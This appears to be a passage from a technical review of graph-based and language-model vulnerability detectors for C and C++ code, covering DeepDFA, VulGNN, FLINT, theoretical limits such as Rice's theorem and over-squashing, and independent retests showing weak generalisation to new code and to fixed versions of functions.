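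The imitation has limits that training cannot remove. With only five rounds, information about the definition `x = 5` would not reach `a[x]` if five unrelated statements stood between them. The classical analysis would keep running until it did.

The missing variable names are a more serious problem. Compare two fragments in which `x` and `y` are both of type `int`:

```c
x = 0;  x = 5;  use(a[x]);
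x = 0;  y = 5;  use(a[x]);
```

The first reads past the end of the array and the second is safe. Both have the same CFG and the same properties at each node, so DeepDFA receives identical input and has to give them the same label. Computing KILL requires knowing which definitions set the same variable, and the encoding leaves that out. The signed-length function `copy_in` contains no assignments, so unless DeepDFA counts parameters as definitions, its input is also identical for the flawed version and the `size_t` repair.

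### DeepDFA's record

Steenhoek and colleagues tested DeepDFA on Big-Vul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions, 6% of which are labeled vulnerable. DeepDFA had a recall of 93% and a precision of 54%, for an F1 of 68%, compared with 27% for Devign and 19% for ReGVD. LineVul, a version of the language model CodeBERT trained to find vulnerabilities, had an F1 of 93% but took over ten hours to train. DeepDFA trained in nine minutes, excluding data preparation. On an ordinary processor, it took 5.8 milliseconds per function, while LineVul took about a second.

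Two of these results suggest that DeepDFA did not learn dataflow analysis. With only the data types of the assigned variables as input, it had an F1 of 68.0%, against 68.3% with all four properties. Training on 755 functions gave 68.2%, almost the same as training on 150,908. A detector that was learning many kinds of flaw should have gained something from 200 times as much data, so DeepDFA more likely learned a simple regularity in Big-Vul. The ablations varied only the four properties and always kept the CFG's edges, so they don't measure how much propagation along those edges contributed.

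A retest this year points the same way. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, had AI agents check labels by trying to trigger each supposed flaw in running code. They then trained and tested several detectors with the original and the corrected labels, on Big-Vul and on a second dataset, DiverseVul. These are the F1 scores in percent:

| Detector | Big-Vul, original | Big-Vul, corrected | DiverseVul, original | DiverseVul, corrected |
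|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 27.0 | 23.6 | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepDFA | 67.8 | 64.6 | 19.3 | 22.2 |
| LineVul | 85.5 | 66.5 | 31.5 | 24.7 |
| CodeT5 (language model) | 88.4 | 70.5 | 32.4 | 22.3 |

DeepDFA outscores Devign on Big-Vul with both the original and the corrected labels. That lead does not hold on DiverseVul, where DeepDFA scores lower than Devign with the original labels and 1.6 points higher with the corrected ones. Each score comes from a single training run, so the 1.6 points may be noise. The 41-point gap on Big-Vul is certainly not noise, but it seems to be due more to Big-Vul itself than to the value of following control flow.

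Steenhoek and colleagues also tested DeepDFA on 22 functions from DbgBench, a set of real bugs that professional developers had diagnosed and fixed. Over three training runs, DeepDFA flagged an average of 8.7 of the 17 buggy functions and did not flag three of the five patched ones. LineVul and another language model, UniXcoder, flagged none of the functions. This comparison favours DeepDFA, but flagging all 22 functions would have given an F1 of 87%, against DeepDFA's 64%, and five patched functions are too few to establish that it can tell a bug from its fix.

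In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) tested that ability on a much larger scale. They trained five detectors on SARD, a US government collection of test programs, many of them synthetic, and then edited the code. Some edits left the flaw in place, such as adding a print statement or the pointless line `if(0==1) return;`. DeepDFA's precision and recall changed by less than 0.2 points, while ReVeal, which resembles Devign, lost about 20 points of recall. DeepDFA did badly on other edits, which removed the flaw. Its verdict changed to "safe" for 49% of repaired off-by-one errors, but for at most 17% of repairs to any of seven other types of memory error. When the repaired flaw was a missing minimum check on an array index, the same kind of mistake as in `copy_in`, the verdict changed for 3% of writes and 6% of reads. A release check that behaved this way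 would keep blocking an agent's change after the agent had fixed it.

DeepDFA's most lasting use may have been as an add-on to language models. Combining its output with UniXcoder's raised the F1 on Big-Vul from 95.1% to 96.5%. Yang, Tian and colleagues (*Security Vulnerability Detection with Multitask Self-Instructed Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2024) attached a network of the same kind to a larger language model. Their system reached 92%, but only 48% on flaws published after the model's training data ended. They concluded that language models had already seen much of the older test data, which makes small gains on Big-Vul hard to interpret.

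### VulGNN's borrowed parts

VulGNN, the small detector from March 2026, uses whole code property graphs, so control flow is again only one of several kinds of edge. Farmer and colleagues tested whether a GNN could perform as well as language models by borrowing their components. They split each node's code into tokens with the tokenizer from StarCoder, a language model for code. Each node keeps eight tokens, each represented by 16 numbers, so its starting vector has 128 numbers. As in a language model, a positional encoding marks the order of the tokens, and attention sets the weight of each neighbour's message.

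The network has 1.10 million parameters (trained numbers). About 786,000 of them are just the table of token vectors, 49,152 tokens times 16, so the part that processes the graph is tiny. Farmer and colleagues compared it with published results on a merged collection of DiverseVul and older datasets, in which 8% of the functions count as vulnerable. Some of their figures, in percent except for size:

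| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 1.28 | 39.8 | 23.8 | 29.8 |
| VulGNN | 1.10 | 44.6 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| CodeBERT, tuned | 125 | 47.9 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| NatGen | 220 | 43.3 | 51.8 | 47.2 |
| CodeT5 Small, tuned | 60 | 61.3 | 39.8 | 48.3 |

VulGNN clearly improves on ReVeal, a GNN of about the same size. It is still far too inaccurate for a release check, since it missed more than half of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the functions it flagged were not vulnerable. The comparison is between whole detectors, so the gain could come from the tokenizer, the attention, the graph or all three.

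Farmer and colleagues conclude that VulGNN could run on ordinary graphics cards, and potentially on processors alone, while language models need dedicated cards with a lot of memory. They infer this from the parameter counts and ran no speed benchmarks. The inference looks weak for CodeT5 Small, the smallest language model in the table. At four bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 240 MB, less than the 449 MB that VulGNN uses in operation, and its F1 is eight points higher. The parameter counts also leave out the work of building the graphs, which took between six and thirteen servers in the experiments. Farmer and colleagues say that many projects already produce such graphs when they run other analysis tools, in which case the extra work may be negligible.

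### Graphs as text for a language model

Other researchers build the graph with a parser, convert it to text and put the text in a language model's prompt instead of using a GNN. The language model needs no extra training for this, and it can combine the graph with what it learned about code in pretraining.

*VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills fixed sentence templates from the AST, CFG and data-flow graph. One of its examples, `copy_bytes`, is nearly identical to the repaired `copy_in`, with an unsigned length `len`. The CFG text lists two paths, one through the true branch to the return and one through the false branch to `memcpy`. The data-flow text traces `len` from the parameter through the condition to the call. The templates don't mention types, so a signed `len` would produce the same text. The model would have to get the type from the source code, which is also in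 the prompt.

VulTriage adds matching entries from the CWE catalogue and a summary of the function written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which then judges whether the function is vulnerable. Each test pair contains a vulnerable function and its fixed version. VulTriage labelled both correctly in 147 of 435 pairs. The best earlier method got 81 pairs right, and random guessing would get about 109. VulTriage flagged 54% of the fixed functions as vulnerable.

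Tang and colleagues ran their ablation on 131 of the pairs. The full system got 55 right. It got 42 right without the graph text, 42 without the model's own summary of the function, and 45 without the CWE entries. The graphs therefore helped about as much as the summary, but the ablation removes all three graphs at once, so it can't isolate the effect of control flow. Each function took 34.5 seconds on average, so checking a change to five functions one after another would take almost three minutes.

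### Control flow on its own

Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026), in *Representation Matters*, did separate the graphs. They gave one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, 107 C and C++ functions, 55 of them vulnerable, in ten different forms. The prompt named the type of weakness to look for, which a release check would not know in advance. The table leaves out two forms that paired the source with a single graph, and counts only valid answers:

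| Prompt contains | Correct | Valid answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 54 | 101 | 53.5 |
| CFG | 70 | 103 | 68.0 |
| Dependence graph | 69 | 100 | 69.0 |
| AST | 75 | 104 | 72.1 |
| Source code and all three graphs | 72 | 98 | 73.5 |
| CFG and dependence graph | 76 | 103 | 73.8 |
| AST and CFG | 82 | 102 | 80.4 |
| AST and dependence graph | 84 | 101 | 83.2 |

The best prompts, which combined the AST and dependence graph, were also shorter than the source code, averaging 7,980 tokens against 10,767. Prompts with graphs alone averaged 5,973 tokens, and those with both source and graphs averaged 12,938. Stoltman and colleagues argue that the extra source code distracts the model from the evidence in the graphs, which they call context dilution.

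A simpler explanation is that the prompts covered different amounts of code. The graphs covered only the function in question, while the source prompts could include other parts of the file. In one case from FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, the function correctly checked a count before allocating memory. The model answered correctly on all six graph-only prompts and incorrectly on every prompt that included source code. In the prompts that combined source and graphs, it focused on a calculation in a different function. The 50,000-character limit also cut off 44% of the source-only prompts but only 11% of the graph-only ones. The experiment had no prompt with just the source code of the function in question, which would have been a fair baseline. The 30-point gap between the first and last rows is therefore poor evidence that a graph is better than code.

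Comparing graph prompts with each other avoids most of this trouble. Adding the CFG to the AST produced seven more correct answers, and so did adding it to the dependence graph. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that control flow helps, but it is weak. Each prompt ran once, and an accuracy near 80% on about 100 functions has a standard error of four percentage points. The text format weakens the evidence further. It lists the code at each node in line order, prints no edge types and adds at most fifteen edges, so the CFG prompts may have helped partly by repeating the important statements.

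Combining the AST with the dependence graph gave only two more correct answers than combining it with the CFG. This suggests that a detector gains little from the order of statements once it has the dependencies. Control flow is still relevant, since tools derive part of the dependence graph from the CFG.

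## What a graph of one function cannot show

Better training data could prevent some of the mistakes that Devign, ReGVD and DeepDFA make. Other mistakes come from their design, either because the graph of a single function lacks the information needed to tell whether the code is vulnerable or because the network can't combine the information it has.

### No analyzer is right about every program

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that finding vulnerabilities is undecidable in general. A short function shows why:

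```c
void f(void)
{
    char buf[4];
    simulate(p);
    buf[9] = 1;
}
```

Suppose `simulate` safely runs some other program `p`, step by step. If `p` finishes, `f` goes on to write past the end of `buf`. If `p` runs forever, the bad write never happens. A perfect detector of such writes could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. (The proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many to check.)

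An analyzer that always answers "vulnerable" or "safe" must therefore be wrong about some programs, but it can avoid one kind of error by accepting the other. For simple variables, reaching-definitions analysis never misses a definition that reaches a statement, but it reports some that don't because it also follows paths the program can never take. Exploit tests, by contrast, raise no false alarms but miss an unknown number of vulnerabilities.

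Tools can still be useful despite the theorem. It covers all possible programs, including contrived ones like `f`, and does not give an error rate for the code people actually write. It also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For instance, one can easily prove that the repaired `copy_in` never copies more than `cap` bytes. An analyzer can also report "unknown" when it finds no proof.

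A trained classifier can't guarantee that it will catch every vulnerability or that it will raise no false alarms. Training reduces its average error on a set of labelled functions, but it can still be wrong about the next function. Lowering the cut-off for Devign's probability would reduce misses and increase false alarms, but a vulnerable function could still score below any cut-off above zero. Wider graphs, specifications and language models can't get around the theorem either, although they can help an analyzer classify more programs correctly.

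### Dependence on callers

The proof about `copy_in` leaves open whether `dst` really has room for `cap` bytes, which depends on the code that calls the function. Many functions have this kind of dependence:

```c
unsigned average(unsigned total, unsigned count)
{
    return total / count;
}

unsigned mean_size(unsigned total, unsigned count)
{
    if (count == 0)
        return 0;
    return average(total, count);
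}
```

Dividing by zero usually crashes a C program. This can't happen in `average` if its only caller is `mean_size`, which never passes it a count of zero. Suppose a coding agent adds a second caller, which passes on a count from a network packet without checking it. An attacker can now crash the program by sending a zero, but the graph of `average` hasn't changed. A detector that is given only `average` labels it the same way in both programs, so it is wrong about one of them. A release check that screens only changed functions would skip `average` and screen the new caller, which contains no division.

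In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) measured how common such dependence is. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of the Devign, Big-Vul and DiverseVul datasets, and two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining them. Only 151 of the 300 functions contained a vulnerability, and the researchers needed information from outside the function to confirm each one. In 73 cases this was the behaviour of another function, and in 64 it was the values that the arguments could take. The other 14 depended on global variables or macros, type declarations or the system running the program. The researchers could also construct a setting in which 82 of 90 functions labelled safe would each be vulnerable.

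The 100% figure reflects a strict standard, under which a function like `average` can never be judged by itself because some caller might check the count. If a project instead required every function to check its own arguments, a detector could fairly flag `average` from its text alone. But this rule would help only with cases that depend on arguments, and it would flag a lot of code that is safe as used.

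Other estimates are lower. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 138 vulnerable functions with a summary of each flaw, and the model classified 99 of them (72%) as needing evidence from outside the function. That evidence was most often in a function that the vulnerable one called. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark in which the supplied code is not enough to recover the label for roughly one CVE in six. These studies used different standards and supplied different amounts of code, so their numbers are hard to compare, but even the lowest would be a serious limit for a release check.

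Detectors can beat chance on such data without the missing context. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. It was 63.2% accurate on Devign's data, about the same as ReGVD's best score on the public version.

Specifications can let a tool check functions one at a time. If `average` has the precondition that `count` is not zero, the tool can verify `average` under that assumption and then check that every caller meets it. However, someone has to write the preconditions or build a tool to infer them.

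A graph that covers more than one function can supply the missing context. Yamaguchi and colleagues linked the Linux kernel's functions by their calls into a graph of 52 million nodes and 87 million edges, although their queries did not yet trace flaws across functions. Newer systems use a language model to select the relevant parts. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes one that takes a function's callers, callees and global variables from a code property graph, then has a model judge which of them matter for security. This selection is necessary because unrelated code can make the flaw harder to find even when all the code fits in the prompt. *Mono* (2025) reports that added context improved language models' detection, but that only about 12% of the graph queries written by a model returned any results.

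Li and colleagues trained a small language model to make such queries through a fixed set of tools. Their system, VulAgentRL, can request callers, callees and data-flow paths from a code property graph of the whole project, and it must cite the nodes that support its label. Part of the training reward depended on citing the same nodes as a stronger model. In tests on pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, VulAgentRL labelled both correctly 37.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.7, which was given only the function, scored 27.3%. JitVul, an earlier agent with similar access to callers and callees, scored 5.1% on the same pairs. Access to context therefore isn't enough if the model can't use it well, and even the best result here is far below what a release check needs.

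### What each graph contributes

Within a single function, the type of graph determines which flaws an analyst can describe. The 88 Linux kernel flaws from 2012 that Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted into twelve types give an idea of the proportions. This table assigns each type to the smallest combination of graphs that describes it as fully as all three together do:

| Graphs needed | Types of flaw, with the number of cases | Total |
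|---|---|---|
| AST | Insecure arguments (1) | 1 |
| AST and CFG | Resource leaks (10), use after free (3) | 13 |
| AST and dependence graph | Missing permission checks (6), division by zero (3) | 9 |
| All three | Memory disclosures (21), buffer overflows (16), null pointers (8), integer overflows (3), integer type issues (1) | 49 |
| No combination | Design errors (10), race conditions (6) | 16 |

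An AST is enough when the flaw lies in a single statement, such as a call to `sprintf` whose format string isn't a constant. It can't relate one statement to another. For example, a function might allocate memory, try to open a file, return early if that fails, and otherwise free the memory at the end. The AST contains both the allocation and the call to `free`, but only the CFG contains the path that returns without freeing the memory. Some use-after-free flaws are also paths in the CFG, from a call to `free` to a later use of the same memory. Others involve several functions, so the CFG of one function doesn't contain them.

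The dependence graph adds information about which values an attacker can control, for example by connecting a number from a network packet to the divisor in a later statement. Together with the AST, it is enough to detect some buffer overflows. Others require all three graphs because the order of statements also matters, such as whether a length check comes before the copy.

A graph of one function cannot show race conditions, because they depend on timing. Suppose a shop's server checks that a voucher is unused, gives the discount and then marks the voucher as used. Two requests that arrive together may both pass the check before either one marks the voucher. Every path through the function is correct, and the flaw exists only when two runs overlap. A CFG can reveal some simpler mistakes in concurrent code, such as an error path that never releases a lock. No graph of the code can show design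 errors, because it doesn't contain the policy the code should have followed. For example, the code may correctly implement a design that lets any employee read all salaries.

These two types made up 16 of the 88 flaws, or 18%. That share comes from one operating system kernel in one year, so it may be quite different in other code. The table also shows only what an expert can express as a query. Zhou and colleagues cited this analysis as a reason to combine graphs in Devign, but a network trained on all three graphs doesn't automatically learn the patterns an expert could express with them. Joining more functions into the graph would cover more leaks and use-after-free flaws. To find design errors, the detector needs a specification, or a language model that can infer the likely intended policy from names, comments and similar code.

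### Checks that are missing

A graph of one function can't show whether the function lacks an authorization check it needs. For example, a web function might take a document's number from a request and delete that document. If users may delete only their own documents, the function needs an ownership check, but leaving it out creates no suspicious node in the graph. The graph looks like that of a safe function that deletes from a list anyone may edit, or of one whose check runs in another file before the function starts. Yamaguchi and colleagues could describe missing permission checks only because the analyst specifies in the query which operations are sensitive and what counts as a check.

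Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, built a system called FLINT to find these flaws without separate rules for every web framework. Its general specification requires a check before a program reads or changes an object that a request selects. The check must be on the same path as the operation, concern both the logged-in user and the object, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. For example, checking that a user may read a document isn't enough to let them delete it.

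To apply this to a particular program, FLINT has a language model list every access to stored data and every statement that seems to guard one. FLINT accepts the list of accesses without checking it, since an extra entry can only cause an extra alarm. It counts a guard only after a conventional analysis has confirmed it in the code. The analysis traces where each value in the guard came from, then follows the control flow to see whether the guard holds on every path to the access. If the analysis can't determine this from the code, FLINT reports a lead instead of a definite finding.

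One flaw that FLINT found was in a business-intelligence platform's code for deleting access tokens, which programs use in place of a password. The code called a permission function and stopped the request if permission was refused. But it passed that function a description built from the caller's identity instead of the stored token, so every caller could delete any token whose identifier they knew. When given the code, the language model reported no flaw and cited the permission call as the guard. FLINT rejected the guard because none of the values in the check came from the stored token.

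FLINT also derives specifications from the rest of the program. If at least two other functions apply a stricter check to the same type of object, it treats that check as the norm. In Mattermost, a team messaging application, the functions for editing and deleting a comment checked whether the caller owned the comment, but the function for restoring a deleted comment did not. The developers have confirmed this flaw, which was one of 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Yang and colleagues found in 44 applications and confirmed with working exploits.

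They also compared FLINT with other tools on 69 functions, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. These are averages over 35 repositories, in percent:

| Detector | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semgrep | 17.1 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Language model alone | 46.7 | 11.1 | 36.7 |
| FLINT | 85.2 | 27.2 | 62.8 |
| Codex CLI (coding agent) | 97.1 | 22.9 | 74.3 |
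| Claude Code (coding agent) | 91.9 | 12.3 | 79.6 |

CodeQL found nothing because it had no query for this kind of flaw in the languages tested. The two coding agents used the same language model as FLINT but could read the whole repository. They did better on these pairs, though Claude Code cost four to five times as much as FLINT. FLINT's advantage is that its clearances rest on code rather than a model's judgment, but they hold only under stated assumptions and only for the accesses that the language model listed.

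The experiment also tests how much control flow matters. When a valid guard counted even if it was not on the path to the access, FLINT flagged 49 of the vulnerable versions instead of 61. It also flagged fewer fixed versions, so the share of pairs it told apart fell only slightly, from 62.8% to 61.1%.

FLINT would be hard to use as a release check. It reported definite findings in 49% of the 786 request-handling functions in five whole applications. Blocking releases only on its highest-confidence findings would affect far fewer functions, but of the 24 findings that the language model had also classified as flaws, 9 were not flaws and 7 had little impact.

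### Limits of message passing

Even when the graph contains all the relevant facts, the network may be unable to relate them. Because information moves one edge per round, a node's final vector depends only on nodes within six edges in Devign and two in ReGVD. The readout combines all nodes, so the label can reflect an allocation and a return that are far apart, but the network does not directly compute whether a path connects them.

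Some of Devign's edges provide shortcuts. Two statements in the same block are only two edges apart in the syntax tree, since both connect to the block's node. But in a block of 40 statements, all 40 send their messages through that node's vector of 200 numbers, which can lose information. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) called this kind of loss over-squashing. It tends to get worse with distance. If every node has three neighbours and no paths rejoin, 189 other nodes lie within six edges of any node. Devign encodes their text alone as 18,900 numbers, and the network has to compress whatever matters into 200.

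Running more rounds extends the reach but puts more information into the same vector. This bottleneck can occur over short distances too. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) describes an artificial task in which every node needs information from only two edges away, yet accuracy fell as the graph grew. *Position* (2026), however, questions whether over-squashing matters much in practical applications. Its effect on vulnerability detectors is therefore uncertain, but a graph of one function leaves out the function's callers regardless of vector size.

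Standard GNNs also can't distinguish certain graphs, however many rounds they run. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that such a network can distinguish two graphs only if the Weisfeiler-Leman test can. As *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) describes it, the test colours each node by its features, then repeatedly recolours every node using its own colour and its neighbours' colours until the number of colours stops growing.

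In a ring of six identical nodes, every node has two neighbours of its own colour. The same is true in two separate triangles of such nodes, so the test never distinguishes the two graphs. A GNN likewise computes the same vector for all twelve nodes, so any readout gives both graphs the same result.

Graphs of code rarely look like this, because their nodes contain different tokens and their edges have types. A weak way of combining vectors may cause more trouble. Xu and colleagues point out that taking the maximum ignores how often a vector occurs. If two calls to `free(p)` had the same vector, a readout that used only the maximum couldn't distinguish a double free, which is a serious memory flaw, from a single harmless call. ReGVD avoids this problem because it also computes a sum.

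Researchers have developed networks that can separate more graphs, for example by giving each node a code for its position or by processing groups of nodes together. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) advises checking whether the ability to separate graphs is what limits a task before choosing a network that needs more computation. For vulnerability detection, the distance between nodes is probably the bigger problem. Adding callers and callees to the graph supplies missing context, but it also lengthens the paths and means each vector must hold information from more nodes. A language model that reads a few selected functions avoids this trade-off because it doesn't pass messages along the graph's edges.

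## Independent tests on code written by people

The published scores for Devign, ReGVD and DeepDFA come from test functions much like their training data, drawn from the same projects and labelled by the same procedure. A release check would have to work on other projects and detect newer flaws, without flagging functions that have already been fixed. Several groups have retested detectors under such conditions, mostly with much worse results.

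As early as 2020, in a paper subtitled "Are We There Yet?", Chakraborty and colleagues, the creators of ReVeal, found that existing detectors did badly on functions they had collected from Chromium and Debian. *Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the F1 of VulDeePecker fell from 85.4% on its usual benchmark to 12.2%, and that of SySeVR from 84.4% to 19.1%. Both detectors read code as a sequence, not as a graph.

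In a spot check, Ding and colleagues found most of Devign's "vulnerable" labels wrong. In 2024 they released PrimeVul, a dataset with cleaner labels and with training and test data split by date. Lu and Lagaisse (2025) report in *From Lab to Reality* that both specialised detectors and GPT-4 could score close to chance on it. Risse and Böhme (2024) tested six techniques on two datasets in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. Detectors that were up to 70% accurate on ordinary test functions could not tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

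### Retests on other datasets

In *It Only Gets Worse*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt seven detectors from their original code and training data and tested them on 230,735 real functions, 12% of them vulnerable. The functions came mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database and the Devign, ReVeal and Big-Vul datasets. They did not test the Devign model, and the only graph-learning detector among the seven was DeepWukong, which applies a graph convolutional network to pieces of code linked by control and data dependence.

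DeepWukong's F1 was 47%, compared with its published 90% on real code. LineVul's fell from 91% to 54%. Two other detectors built on language models, PILOT and PDBERT, stayed within three points of their published scores, but those were only 55% and 59%. All four detectors scored above the 21% that flagging every function would give on this data, but more than half of DeepWukong's flags were false, and it missed almost half of the vulnerable functions.

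The results also varied a lot by type of weakness. DeepWukong was at least 90% accurate on three of the ten types tested, and all three were memory or integer errors. It was 62.5% accurate on command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run system commands. Wang and colleagues then ran a test on 20 CVEs from 2024, in which PDBERT found 11 and SySeVR found 2. Like Devign's own CVE test, this test can't measure false alarms.

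Wang and colleagues also edited 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions to see what made them hard to classify. DeepWukong labelled 37.5% of the originals correctly. Simplifying the control flow raised this to 42.5%, removing calls to outside functions to 44%, and replacing values set at run time with constants to 47%. The sample is small, so the differences between these gains mean little, but accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing after each edit.

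Lu and Lagaisse tested Devign itself. They trained Devign, ReVeal, LineVul and VulBERTa (another small language model) on each of four datasets in turn, then tested every version on all four, after removing duplicate functions. The datasets were Big-Vul, the public part of Devign's data, Juliet (a collection of synthetic test programs) and ICVul, which has 15,396 functions from CVE fixes and leaves out doubtful commits.

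Devign reached 55% accuracy on its own dataset, where labeling every function "safe" would score 54%. The tested model was presumably a reconstruction and may be weaker than the original. On Big-Vul, its accuracy was 94% but its F1 was only 17%, because very few of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable. The version trained on Devign's dataset had an F1 of 22% on Juliet.

ReVeal, which uses similar gated layers, gives a fuller picture. The table has its F1 scores in percent. The last row follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset:

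| ReVeal trained on | Tested on Juliet | Devign data | Big-Vul | ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 72.9 | 57.0 | 9.9 | 54.9 |
| Devign data | 51.6 | 63.8 | 12.2 | 48.9 |
| Big-Vul | 0.5 | 0.5 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| ICVul | 42.6 | 53.6 | 9.1 | 58.2 |
| Flagging every function | 54 | 63 | 11 | 58 |

Twelve of these scores come from testing ReVeal on a dataset it wasn't trained on, and only one of them beats flagging everything as vulnerable, by about a point. Even when trained and tested on the same dataset, ReVeal clearly beats that baseline only on Juliet and Big-Vul. Language models failed in much the same way. LineVul trained on Big-Vul had an F1 of 91% on Big-Vul, 13% on ICVul, 2% on Devign's data and 0% on Juliet.

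The four datasets differ in projects, labels, size and balance, so the experiment doesn't show which difference lowered performance. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lu and Lagaisse included ReGVD in their tests. The closest thing to a retest comes from the DeepDFA experiments, where ReGVD had an F1 of 19% on Big-Vul.

### New flaws in Linux and Chromium

For a more realistic test, Lu and Lagaisse built VentiVul from 100 Linux and 100 Chromium CVEs, all disclosed from May 2025 onwards and so newer than the detectors' training data. They took every function they could extract from the affected files, 13,326 in total, of which about 2% were vulnerable. For each of 263 vulnerable functions they also kept the fixed version. ReVeal represented the graph detectors and LineVul the language models. Devign was not in this round. The results, in percent:

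| Detector and training data | Recall | Precision | F1 | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal, Juliet | 61.8 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| ReVeal, Devign data | 99.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| ReVeal, Big-Vul | 24.4 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| ReVeal, ICVul | 93.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| LineVul, Juliet | 81.4 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| LineVul, Devign data | 100.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| LineVul, Big-Vul | 35.0 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
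| LineVul, ICVul | 65.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

The versions with recall near 100% achieved it by flagging almost every function. ReVeal trained on Big-Vul had the best F1, but it missed three quarters of the vulnerable functions, and about 19 of every 20 of its flags were counted as false. Some of those flags may point to real flaws that nobody has reported yet, since the test counts every function unrelated to the fix as safe. Precision would still be low unless there were a great many such flaws.

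ReVeal's results also exclude the functions that its preprocessing could not handle. Lu and Lagaisse do not report how many, but their per-project percentages are consistent with ReVeal having processed 97 of the 100 Linux CVEs and only 14 of the 100 from Chromium, which is mostly C++. Parser failures seem to have removed most of the Chromium CVEs from the test. ReGVD's design avoids such failures.

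Lu and Lagaisse also tried four open-weight language models without special training. The best told apart 5.75% of the pairs. All four date from before May 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters, so their scores don't indicate how well current models would do.

### Telling a function from its fix

One of the Linux pairs in VentiVul, for CVE-2025-37791, differs by a single character. The vulnerable version passes `sizeof(rpl)`, the size of a pointer, to another function. The fixed version passes `sizeof(*rpl)`, the size of the data the pointer points to. The mistake could corrupt the stack. The fix adds one node to the AST and leaves the CFG unchanged.

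Pairs like this make a strict test because the two versions share almost everything a detector could use as a shortcut, including the project, names, length and coding style. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and passes the fixed one, so one that flags everything scores zero despite perfect recall.

On VentiVul, the flags depended little on whether the flaw was present. When trained on Big-Vul, ReVeal flagged 32 of the 131 vulnerable functions it could process, and it still flagged 25 of those 32 after they were fixed. LineVul, trained on the same data, flagged 92 of 263 and still flagged 86 of those after the fix.

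In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained detectors entirely on such pairs. They tested two language models, CodeBERT and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but no graph-based detector. Their 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions cover memory and resource errors. They cut functions over 1,500 characters down to the changed lines and up to eight lines of context. This makes the task easier than checking code before release, when the location of any vulnerability is unknown.

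Accuracy on the 845 test pairs was still only 60.5% to 62.7%, where chance is 50%. Every version flagged at least 39% of the fixed functions as vulnerable. To separate the causes of failure, Ievtushenko and colleagues divided the test pairs into groups. Some pairs resembled the training data. Others had a known weakness type but an unfamiliar kind of fix, came from projects excluded from training, or belonged to CVEs disclosed in 2024, which were also excluded.

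CodeBERT, trained with an extra objective to separate vulnerable functions from fixed ones, correctly labelled both functions in 39.5% of the familiar pairs. The share fell to 22.5% for new kinds of fix, 19.8% for the later CVEs and 18.9% for new projects. All three are below the 25% expected from random guessing, and Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that the model systematically misclassifies unfamiliar fixes.

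That conclusion goes too far, because a detector's labels for two nearly identical functions are not independent. A pair can get two right labels, the same label twice (so one is right), or two wrong ones. If p is the share of pairs with both right and s the share with the same label twice, then

accuracy = p + s/2

For new projects, accuracy was 51.7%, and the detector labelled both versions correctly in 18.9% of pairs. This implies that it gave both versions the same label in 65.6% of pairs and swapped the labels in 15.5%. It mostly failed to separate the versions, and when it did separate them, it was right only slightly more often than wrong. For the later CVEs, where accuracy was 57.4%, the same calculation gives 19.8% of pairs right and 5% swapped, which is a real signal but covers few pairs.

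### Distance from the training data

Ievtushenko and colleagues also looked for a way to predict these failures. They turned each function into a vector with CodeBERT, rescaled the vectors so that common features of code would not dominate, and measured the distance to the most similar training function:

distance(x) = 1 − cos(E(x), E(nearest training function))

Here E is the rescaled vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Ievtushenko and colleagues then sorted the test functions by distance into ten groups of 169. Accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest, while the share of fixed functions that CodeBERT flagged rose from 16.7% to 63.1%. Accuracy in the nearest group may be inflated, because they removed exact copies of training functions but near copies could remain.

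A separate measure compares how close each fixed function lies to vulnerable and to fixed training examples. Among the tenth of functions relatively farthest from the vulnerable examples, CodeBERT raised a false alarm on 9.4%, compared with 58.8% among the tenth relatively closest to them. This makes sense if the detector works largely by resemblance, because a repaired function still looks like the vulnerable functions it came from.

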